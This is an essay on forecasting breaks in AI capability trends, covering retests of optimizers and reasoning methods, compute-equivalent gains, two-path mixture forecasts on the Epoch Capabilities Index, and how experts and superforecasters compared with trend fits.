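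That would have been a mistake. In December, Qiu and colleagues reported that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided they adjusted its settings correctly as the model grew. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. Several of the original retesters partly changed their view in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Muon alone still gained about 10 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, but holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant raised the gain to between 20 and 30 percent. At 8 billion parameters, the improved version finished with a lower loss than AdamW, although the team had chosen the settings for both runs by hand. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many training tokens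 to match Muon across most of the training lengths tested.

By then developers had decided for themselves to use Muon. DeepSeek-V4 and its successor both use it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds that work on two competing models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, had confirmed the benefit of a refinement that treats parts of the attention mechanism separately.

Even so, Muon is not known to have caused a trend break. If it is worth a 1.4-fold increase in training compute, and frontier compute grows four- to sixfold a year, then adopting it puts a company two to three months ahead. Muon was a real advance, but the existing trend already consists of gains of that size, so it was a false alarm for anyone who expected scores to jump.

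### Reasoning papers after R1

The release of R1 quickly prompted many papers that applied reinforcement learning to small models and reported large gains in mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of these models on six benchmarks with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the others.

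Benchmark scores can move by several points when nothing important changes. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. In one study, changing only the random seed moved scores on small tests by 5 to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8 points. A ten-point gain reported from a single run may therefore not reflect any real improvement.

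Nine of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It scored 28.7 percent on the 2024 AIME in the retest. The creators of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but these now scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent, well within the noise. Two others improved on the 2024 exam without a significant gain on the 2025 one, a sign of overfitting. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks, with 37.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and 30.3 percent on the 2025 exam, where the starting model had 22.3. (Two of the nine had aimed for shorter answers rather than better ones.)

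| Retest | What it covered | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Over 40 transformer changes, 223 million parameters | About five |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 transformer changes, 1.2 billion parameters | Two, one of which also trained at 3 billion |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | Ten optimizers, up to 1.2 billion parameters | Speedups of at most 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Nine reinforcement-learning versions of one model | One |

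Excluding the optimizers, roughly one method in ten held up. This figure is only a rough guide, because none of these sets was a random sample and most of the methods were modest changes that nobody had presented as a new paradigm.

The reasoning retest also shows that a low survival rate can mislead. Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation of the 2024 break, but a reader who judged it by these nine models would have dismissed it. Their starting model had already learned from R1, which left less to gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues found significant improvements when other teams applied reinforcement learning to models without that preparation, though these were usually smaller than the improvements from ordinary instruction tuning by the models' developer. One paper's failure is weak evidence against the broader method, particularly if the paper tested it on a small model.

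### Failure, absorption and delay

A method that has produced no break may have failed because it doesn't work well enough for anyone to keep it. Developers may have absorbed it into leading models while scores stayed on trend, or it may need more time. Failure and absorption both count as false alarms under the definition used here, though a forecaster learns different things from each. A method that may need more time can't be classified until someone sets a deadline.

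**State-space models** are a good example of absorption. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the new token's representation, hₜ is the summary, and A and B control what the model forgets and what it takes in. The computation grows only in proportion to the sequence length. Mamba, the best-known design, appeared in December 2023, and many people saw it as a possible successor to the transformer.

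Three years later, state-space models have not replaced the transformer. Their layers mostly appear in hybrids that alternate them with attention. According to *CLASP* (2026), hybrids such as Jamba and Nemotron match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks and cost much less to train and run, but they were historically weaker at deep reasoning. The newer Nemotron 3 family also does well at reasoning, with help from reinforcement learning. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites many of these hybrids, including Samba, Zamba and Falcon-H1. DeepSeek-V4 instead compressed the attention mechanism to process long texts more efficiently. Mamba's supporters were right about the problem and partly right about the solution, but anyone who forecast that it would cause a jump in frontier scores has so far been wrong. Closed models could contain such layers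 without outsiders knowing.

**Reasoning in hidden states** looks more like delay. A latent reasoning model does not write its chain of thought as text. As *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the basic design, the network takes its own internal state hₜ, a long list of numbers, and feeds it back as the next input:

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of these silent steps, the model writes its answer in the usual way. The attraction is bandwidth. A token from a vocabulary of 65,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers.

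Papers from 2026 differ widely on latent reasoning. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) calls the move to it "a fundamental paradigm change". *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points to results in which it beats written reasoning on tasks that require exploring several paths and backtracking. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that hidden states can also carry noise and spurious correlations, or drift away from the meanings the model learned in pretraining. In October, *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) still compared latent reasoning with written chains of thought and trained its latent model on written chains, so the method still partly depends on written reasoning. None of these papers credits latent reasoning with a frontier score.

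It is too early to call this a false alarm, because Coconut, the paper that made the idea popular, came out only two years ago, in December 2024. A count made in March 2024, when STaR was also two years old, would have listed it as a false alarm just before the break. The count therefore needs a fixed window, and three years would cover the lags of both STaR and the first learned verifiers. Mamba has just passed that limit, and Coconut will reach it in a year. A longer window turns some false alarms into signals, but it also makes the warnings vaguer about timing.

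Tree search belongs somewhere between failure and absorption, since DeepSeek gave it up for R1 and later researchers brought it back inside reinforcement learning.

### Can anyone pick the winners?

Perhaps experts can do better than these base rates by judging each idea on its merits. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, removed the results, and asked which idea had scored better on more benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time.

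They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 pairs of ideas in their own specialties. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority was right 48.9 percent of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0 percent, but the team picked those experts by their results on the same questions, which inflates the figure. Experts often wrongly chose the more mathematically complicated idea.

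Leading language models also did no better than chance when the team simply asked them. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers published before June 2024. This system got 64.4 percent of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585. It also got 21 of 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas right (63.6 percent), but that sample is too small to rule out luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at a similar task.

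So a trained model can learn something from a description of an idea. But choosing between two ideas is much easier than finding three papers among a hundred. If the system correctly identified 77 percent of true signals and 77 percent of duds, its precision at a base rate of 3 percent would be 9.4 percent, about the same as the invented reader's. Another problem is that the winners in the answer key come from the papers' own tables, so the system learned to predict what researchers would report. The retests show how often such reports fail to hold up elsewhere.

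*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) is a broader study that tested six models using 4,760 advances in eight sciences, dated between January 2024 and March 2026. All six models are older than the best models of December 2026.

The models were good at predicting how an advance would happen but poor at predicting whether one would. Given four possible mechanisms, GPT-5.4 chose the right one for 79.2 percent of the advances that came after its training data ended. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it was right 49.1 percent of the time. No model scored above 52.6 percent on these questions, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent.

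One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of compound strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a specific finding seemed unlikely by that date, but it answered yes to an altered version that was false. Its reasoning about base rates was sensible, but it failed to identify which of the two unlikely claims was true.

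The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and by almost three years for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error may come from the design, because the collection included only advances that had already happened. The slow ones are missing, so even an unbiased forecaster would look pessimistic. Giving the models more of the earlier literature reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

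The multiple-choice questions are written as if the advance will occur, but a forecaster doesn't know whether it will. Readers of the papers that preceded o1 didn't know either.

### Features that might raise precision

If reading the idea isn't enough, a reader can look for other evidence. In the invented example, a feature four times as common among true signals as among duds would raise the probability of a break from 3 to 11 percent. A second, equally strong feature would raise it to 33 percent, but only if the two were independent. Real features tend to occur together, because companies copy and hire for the methods that already look good at scale.

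Replication by rivals has the most support. Two of the small changes that helped in the 2021 transformer study, the SwiGLU activation function and a simpler kind of normalization, were part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline five years later. Muon also spread from one developer to its competitors. These cases connect replication with adoption, which is a weaker outcome than a break. Nobody in these studies checked how many replicated methods went unused. Waiting for rivals to replicate a method also uses up the lead time, as it would have with o1.

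Researchers have partly tested whether gains hold or grow with scale. Seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues trained successfully at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters all still helped at the larger size, but their ranking changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. A small experiment may thus show that a method helps without showing how much it will help at scale. The trend in a method's gains can also mislead, since Muon's advantage shrank, held steady or grew with scale depending on how each team set it up. A rising gain would be more convincing if two teams with different code had measured it, but small tests can't provide this evidence for a method that helps only at scale.

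We can still only guess whether hiring by large laboratories signals a coming break. OpenAI moved people and chips to reasoning before o1, but that is one success identified afterwards, and we have no count of the teams that laboratories built around methods that failed. In the nearest experiment, Wen, Si and colleagues attached the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas and found that this did not lead their system to favor those ideas. That check measures the system's bias, not whether laboratories back the right methods. A proper test would collect job advertisements from a past year, list every method they mention, and track each method for three years.

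## Turning a signal into a forecast

Most promising papers lead to no break, so a sensible forecast based on one includes two paths for the frontier score, one on which the old trend continues and one on which it breaks, with a probability for each. The forecaster has to estimate the slope of the old trend and the probability, date and size of the break. The size is usually the hardest to get from a paper.

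### A mixture of two paths

Let S be today's frontier score, s₀ the old slope in points a year, and T the number of years to the date of interest. If the trend continues, the score will be about

S + s₀T

If the trend breaks after τ years, with a jump of J points and a new slope s₁, the score will be about

S + s₀τ + J + s₁(T − τ)

Scores scatter around either path, so each needs a probability distribution. The forecast is a weighted mixture of them:

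F(y) = (1 − p) F₀(y) + p Σ w(τ) F₁(y | τ)

F(y) is the chance that the score will be y or lower, and p is the chance of a break before the target date. F₀ and F₁ are the distributions around the two paths. The weights w(τ) spread the break over its possible dates and add up to 1.

Take the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in early September 2024, a few days before o1-preview. The frontier stood at 130. At the old slope of 6 points a year, it would reach 137.5 by December 2025, 15 months later. Suppose instead that the trend breaks at once, with a jump of 6 points and a new slope of 14. The score then reaches 130 + 6 + 17.5 = 153.5. With a 30 percent chance of the break, the mean forecast is

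0.7 × 137.5 + 0.3 × 153.5 = 142.3

The actual record, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro set on 11 December 2025, was 155.1 in Epoch AI's data.

A later break leaves less time on the steeper slope, so each month of delay lowers the final score by two-thirds of a point. A break after six months would lead to a score of 149.5. If the break is equally likely at any time in the 15 months, the final score on the break path averages 148.5, and the mean of the whole forecast falls to 140.8.

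A forecaster with no particular date in mind can instead assume a constant chance h of a break each month. The chance of at least one break in 15 months is then 1 − (1 − h)^15, so a 30 percent chance over the whole period corresponds to an h of about 2.4 percent. This forecast is easy to update because each month that passes without a break drops out of the calculation.

### The mean hides most of the forecast

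The mean is a poor summary of a forecast with two peaks. Judged by its mean, the mixture looks only a little better than the trend fit, missing the outcome by 12.8 points compared with 17.6.

To see the rest of the distribution, suppose that scores scatter around each path with a standard deviation of 3 points. That roughly matches the 90 percent interval of five points either way that Epoch AI gives for its non-reasoning line in early 2025. (Epoch AI gets its intervals by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each line.)

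| Forecast made in September 2024 for December 2025 | Mean | Chance of a score above 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend fit alone | 137.5 | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 30% chance of a break, at a random date | 140.8 | 11% |
| 30% chance of an immediate break | 142.3 | 26% |
| Certain and immediate break | 153.5 | 88% |

The trend fit gives a score above 150 almost no chance, while the mixture with an immediate break gives it about one chance in four. The two means differ by less than five points, but anyone who had to prepare for a model scoring above 150 would have acted differently on the two forecasts. The mixture's 90 percent interval runs from 133 to 156 and includes the outcome, while the trend fit's interval ends at about 142.

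The mixture gives only an 11 percent chance of a score within two points of its mean, 142.3, because that range lies between the two paths. A score within two points of the old trend is three times as likely. A forecaster who published only the median, 139.2, would seem to have made almost no allowance for a break.

Odds of 1 in 65,000 are not credible, because they depend on the trend being certain to continue. Even a small chance of a break would be far larger than that.

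### What a forecaster could have known

Nobody could have made this exact forecast in September 2024, because ECI did not yet exist and the size of the break comes from models that appeared later. The 6-point jump is roughly the distance from the old record to the scores of o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6). The slope of 14 comes from the reasoning models that followed.

Even the old slope involves some hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted its line of 6 points a year to models released up to February 2025. A line through only the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises about 2.3 points a year, which would have taken the frontier to 133. The longer series that starts in December 2021 gives about 8 points a year, enough to reach 140, though Epoch AI warns in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. A forecast from the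 trend could therefore have been anywhere from 133 to 140, all far below the outcome.

The size of the break matters more. Before o1, most papers on self-training reported gains of around five or six percentage points on mathematics tests. A reader might have translated that into a jump of 3 ECI points and a new slope of 8, which would have ended the break path at 143. With the same 30 percent chance of a break, the chance of passing 150 would have been 0.3 percent. A forecaster who read the right papers and gave the break a fair probability could still have been badly surprised.

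One remedy is to give J and s₁ their own distributions, with some weight on large values. Another is to revise the forecast quickly. In the example, o1-mini's score of 136.6 is about ten times as likely on the break path as on the old one, so it would have raised the chance of a break from 30 to about 80 percent on the day of release. This calculation again uses a jump known only afterward, and it ignores the delay before anyone has tested a new model on enough benchmarks.

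An alarm based on scores alone is less convincing. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and found that fitting two joined lines could usually detect it within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, the procedure raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Even if the procedure caught every real acceleration, an alarm would therefore raise a 30 percent chance of acceleration to only 53 percent. On the real data for 2024, the procedure found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the researchers' twofold threshold.

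### Estimating the size of a break from papers

A paper usually reports its gain on one benchmark, so a forecaster needs some way to compare a gain of five points on one test with a gain of ten on another. Compute-equivalent gain does this by converting each into extra training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and three colleagues, sets out the calculation:

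1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the new method.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their estimate for process reward models shows how this works. In OpenAI's experiments, a model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher, 72 percent against 52. Grading each step instead of only the final answer added about 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are worth

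200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so step grading did as much as an eightfold increase in training compute.

| Method | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Several reasoning tests | Over 9 | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | School mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times |
| Process instead of outcome rewards | Competition mathematics | About 8 | Unchanged |
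| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| Agent that searches a tree of actions | Short programming tasks | Over 10 | About 80 times |

Most of the methods in the survey raised scores on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. A reader in December 2023 had good reason to think that methods applied after pretraining could raise scores substantially.

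The individual figures are much less reliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the data for each method from a single paper, whose researchers had probably chosen benchmarks that suited the method. Many of the figures are only lower bounds. The gain also varies with the task. For example, Toolformer had access to a translation system but was no better at translation. For chain-of-thought prompting, the survey compared models in Google's PaLM family, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. That made extra compute look less useful, so prompting looked more useful by comparison. Data from newer models showed much smaller gains.

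A large gain may also mean only that extra compute hardly helps on the benchmark. The straight-line method gave Minerva's technical training and majority voting a combined gain of 1,200,000 on MATH, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Ordinary PaLM models improved so slowly on MATH as compute increased that any real progress looked enormous by comparison.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning training in 2025, nearly a year after o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

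This estimate has different weaknesses:

- **Longer answers.** Some of the gain comes from test-time compute, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. For the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally.
- **Guessed pairs.** OpenAI has not said which base model it used for o1 or o3. Epoch AI assumed GPT-4o, and assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.
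- **Other progress.** Pretraining methods were improving at the same time, which changes the curve used for the comparison and may have made the estimate too low.
- **Choice of tests.** The benchmarks used for the estimate have answers that are easy to check, which suits reasoning models. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's wider collection showed essentially no improvement.

For forecasting, the bigger problem is that this estimate required o1's scores and so could not have predicted them.

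### From extra compute to index points

To use a compute-equivalent gain in the mixture, a forecaster has to turn it into points on the index. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute in three families of Llama models. One unit on their original scale equals about 24 ECI points, so their average result implies

gain in ECI points ≈ 4 × ln(compute-equivalent gain)

A tenfold gain then corresponds to a jump of about 9 points, or about 7 to 11 if the Llama families are used separately. The 9-point estimate is reasonably close to the 6-point jump in the example, given that ECI covers many tasks on which reasoning helps less than it does in mathematics. Epoch AI's full range of gains, from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, would give jumps of 0 to 18 points.

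But a compute-equivalent gain measures only a single jump, not the slope afterward. In the example, the break adds 16 points by December 2025, 6 from the jump and 10 from the steeper slope. With a jump of 9 points and no change in slope, the forecast would have been 146.5, still almost 9 points too low.

Forecasting the slope requires estimating how much further developers can scale the method. Epoch AI thought the first reasoning models had probably needed less than 20 percent more training compute than their base models. Developers can quickly scale up a method that uses so little compute before it becomes a major expense, which is a reason to expect several years' worth of gains in a short time. In September 2024, however, only OpenAI knew whether scores would keep rising with more of this training.

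### Gains the trend already includes

Adding the full value of every new method to a trend fit counts some progress twice, because the trend already reflects a steady supply of new methods. Multiplying the gains in the table above for chain-of-thought prompting, verifiers and process rewards gives a combined gain of at least 1,800, or about 30 ECI points by the formula above, which is more than the entire 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Davidson and colleagues suspected that methods used together for the same task have diminishing returns, though they had too little data to measure this.

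A better calculation adds only the part of a method's gain that exceeds what new methods usually contribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone, with training compute held fixed, would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year, out of a total of 0.55. If the share was similar before the break, new methods supplied about 3 of the old trend's 6 points a year. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of a little over 2 adds the same 3 points, so if it were the year's only advance, it would only keep progress on trend.

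Reasoning training, at 9 points, clearly exceeds the usual flow. Over a year, it should add about 6 points to the forecast if developers drop their other projects to work on it, or the full 9 if those projects continue as before. These numbers are rough because Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress range from no efficiency gain per year to a 50-fold gain.

Forecasters can make the same mistake when estimating the chance of a break. STaR, ReST-EM and GRPO all train a model on whether its answers are right. They are versions of one method, so they will mostly succeed or fail together. If each paper has a 30 percent chance of leading to a break, the chance that at least one does should be much closer to 30 percent than to the 66 percent a forecaster would get by treating them as independent.

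After a break, the new scores gradually enter the trend fit. Someone who fitted a line to the reasoning models in late 2025 and then added 9 points for reasoning training would have counted its effect twice.

### Was the trend fit really so wrong?

If trends already include ordinary innovation, a forecaster in 2024 might have been able to rely on the trend alone, but the evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, deliberately choosing the least favorable date, just before reasoning models appeared. They found that the trend would have "slightly underestimated" capabilities over the next year. But the trend fit in the example above misses by 17.6 points, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

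Part of the difference comes from the horizon. Ho and colleagues looked one year ahead, to early September 2025, when the record was GPT-5's 150. At 6 points a year, the trend fit would have reached 136 by then, 14 points too low. Their data also go back further and have a steeper slope before April 2024, equivalent to about 8.4 ECI points a year. That slope gives a forecast of 138.4, which is 11.6 points too low.

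The line they extended was probably even steeper, because a fit to all the frontier models up to September 2024 includes the faster months after April. That would narrow the gap further. Whether the remaining gap counts as "slightly" is a matter of judgment. A miss of half a unit does not look large on a scale where GPT-5 scores 2.65, but it represents more than ten months of progress at the average pace of 0.55 units a year. The trend fit was good enough to predict that models would keep improving steadily, but not whether a given capability would arrive in 2025 or 2026.

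### Forecasting agents with two kinds of framework

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a trend fit for agents that made an explicit allowance for better frameworks. It works in two steps. A straight line first predicts a model's Elo rating, a chess-style score based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, from its release date. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

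rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

They tested the two-step method and five others on past data for 38 models, fitting each method to earlier models and using it to predict later ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on frontier models, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A version that replaced the Elo rating with a general score computed from several benchmarks did slightly better, but too few frontier models had the necessary results. Some test windows were only two months long, which makes them a weak check on a forecast for the following year.

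At the time, a model's score depended heavily on the framework it ran in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in a simple framework built by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2 percent in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one from the scores of 17 models in the simple framework and one that added the best results on public leaderboards.

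| Framework | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest available outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 74.2% (Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent) |
| Best available | 87% | 80.9% (best score at the end of 2025) |

The forecast for the best frameworks was about 6 points too high, a good result for a prediction made nearly a year ahead. The error would have been larger a few weeks earlier, since *The November Revolution* describes a rise from the low 70s to nearly 80 percent during November 2025. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best score to reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score had passed 90 percent by spring 2026, although memorized answers may have raised it.

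The forecast for simple frameworks was about 20 points too low. The comparison is imperfect, because mini-SWE-agent is a different program and Pimpale and colleagues limited each run to 50 messages. Still, they had expected elaborate frameworks to score 33 points higher than simple ones, and by the end of 2025 most of that gap had closed. The allowance for frameworks therefore predicted the top score fairly well but was a poor guide to where the improvement would come from.

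Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had fitted nearly all their forecasts to models from before o1, and that reasoning models might make progress faster than they predicted. They did not give this a probability, and their distributions for when each benchmark would reach a high score have a longer tail toward later dates. Mixing in a scenario of faster progress would have moved some probability to earlier dates. This would have improved the forecast for simple frameworks but worsened the one for the best frameworks, which was already too high. A correct signal about models can therefore make a benchmark forecast worse if the trend already includes gains that the new models will replace.

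### A possible break in November 2026

The same method applies to a recent record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on ECI, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Astra had been close to that trend. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a score of 166, which Epoch AI's trend line reached in late September.

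The line reaches 168 when extended to 12 November, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the line, about the size of the jump in 2024, but just inside the interval. Some of the gap may come from a change in the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a new way of calculating it in early November, so the new score and the old line may not be exactly comparable.

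A forecast for November 2027 could start from three paths. If the frontier falls back to the old line, it will reach about 182. If it keeps its 6-point lead but grows at the old pace, it will reach 188. If it keeps the lead and grows at twice the old pace, it will reach 202. After three months the last two paths will be only 3.5 points apart, little more than the usual scatter between models. After six months the difference will be 7 points, and the scores should begin to show which path the frontier is on.

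## Comparing research followers with trend fits

By November 2027 we will know which of those three paths came closest to the actual scores, but a single forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. We need many forecasts made under the same rules to learn whether people who follow research forecast better than a trend fit. Several contests, surveys and personal records partly meet this need.

### What a fair test needs

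Forecasters have to record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, on questions with a deadline and a fixed rule for deciding the answer. They also have to write down their reasons, because someone who correctly predicts a jump may have read about a new training method or may only have noticed that last year's scores rose quickly. For each question, someone also has to fit a trend on the same date, using the same scores, because a rise that surprises the public may still follow the earlier trend.

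The scoring rule has to be strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they really believe. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent but reports q expects a score of

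0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²

which is lowest at q = 0.3. Simply counting right and wrong answers would not do, because this forecaster would score just as well by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

For a benchmark score y, a forecaster gives a whole distribution, and a common proper score is the logarithm of the density f that the distribution puts on the outcome. The research follower's advantage on one question is then

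ln f_research(y) − ln f_trend(y)

and the test looks at the average over many questions.

An overconfident trend fit can easily bias this comparison. In the September 2024 example, with scores scattered around each path with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mixture forecast with a 30 percent chance of an immediate break put nearly eight million times as much density on the actual ECI record as the trend fit did. Widening the trend fit's standard deviation to 8 points without moving its center reduces the ratio to about eight. Most of the mixture's advantage therefore came from allowing for a large surprise, which doesn't require reading papers. A fair trend fit needs an error range based on how far such fits have missed before. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a good model for the baseline because it judged each curve on later scores.

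None of the main contests so far meets all these conditions. Their organizers sort people by profession or past accuracy, not by what they read, so expertise has to serve as a rough proxy for following research. An economist on an AI panel may never have read a paper on reinforcement learning, while an amateur forecaster may have read STaR the week it came out.

### Experts against superforecasters

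Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy, mostly in contests about world politics. It is not obvious that they should also be good at forecasting AI. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests that domain knowledge could improve forecasts in a field as complex as machine learning.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers so far. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

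| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts clearly did better here. By the logarithmic score, their advantage is equivalent to giving each outcome about 2.8 times as much probability. But the same wave of progress decided all four questions, so they provide much weaker evidence than four independent questions would. The experts were also surprised, having thought an Olympiad gold so soon was very unlikely even though papers on learned verifiers, chain-of-thought prompting and self-taught reasoning had all appeared by the spring of 2022.

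Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat trend extrapolation.

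This is a poor result for human judgment, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and simple algorithms do well on those. The institute's summary compares forecasters with the algorithms only across all subjects combined. Straight-line extrapolation should have been least accurate on AI benchmarks, and an Olympiad medal has no earlier series of scores to extend. Experts beat superforecasters on AI, but we can't tell from these results whether either group beat a trend fit there.

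The climate questions suggest that the AI experts' success may simply reflect optimism about their own subject. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

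There is some sign that machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved over time, which would be harder to explain by a fixed level of optimism. The 2021 contest whose forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH was part of a series that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed until 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers may have learned from the first year only that scores were rising faster than they had thought.

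Crowds did better in older results from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus found that its combined forecasts on AI clearly beat naive baselines. Open Philanthropy published a study of the platform's AI Progress Tournament that found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress. If forecasts are well calibrated, outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles of the predicted distributions, and the tournament's outcomes were even enough to pass a statistical test. Another version of the study, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no miss that seemed to come from a surprising paper published just before the deadline.

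Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus series, who included AI safety experts, had a much better average log score on numerical questions (1.766 against 0.701), but their questions were different and may have been easier. Both contests came before reasoning models, so they mostly show how well crowds forecast while a trend holds.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI had announced o1 more than two months earlier, so the 421 respondents had to judge how far the break would raise scores over the next year rather than foresee the break itself.

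They were not typical of the public, or of AI researchers. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
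| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
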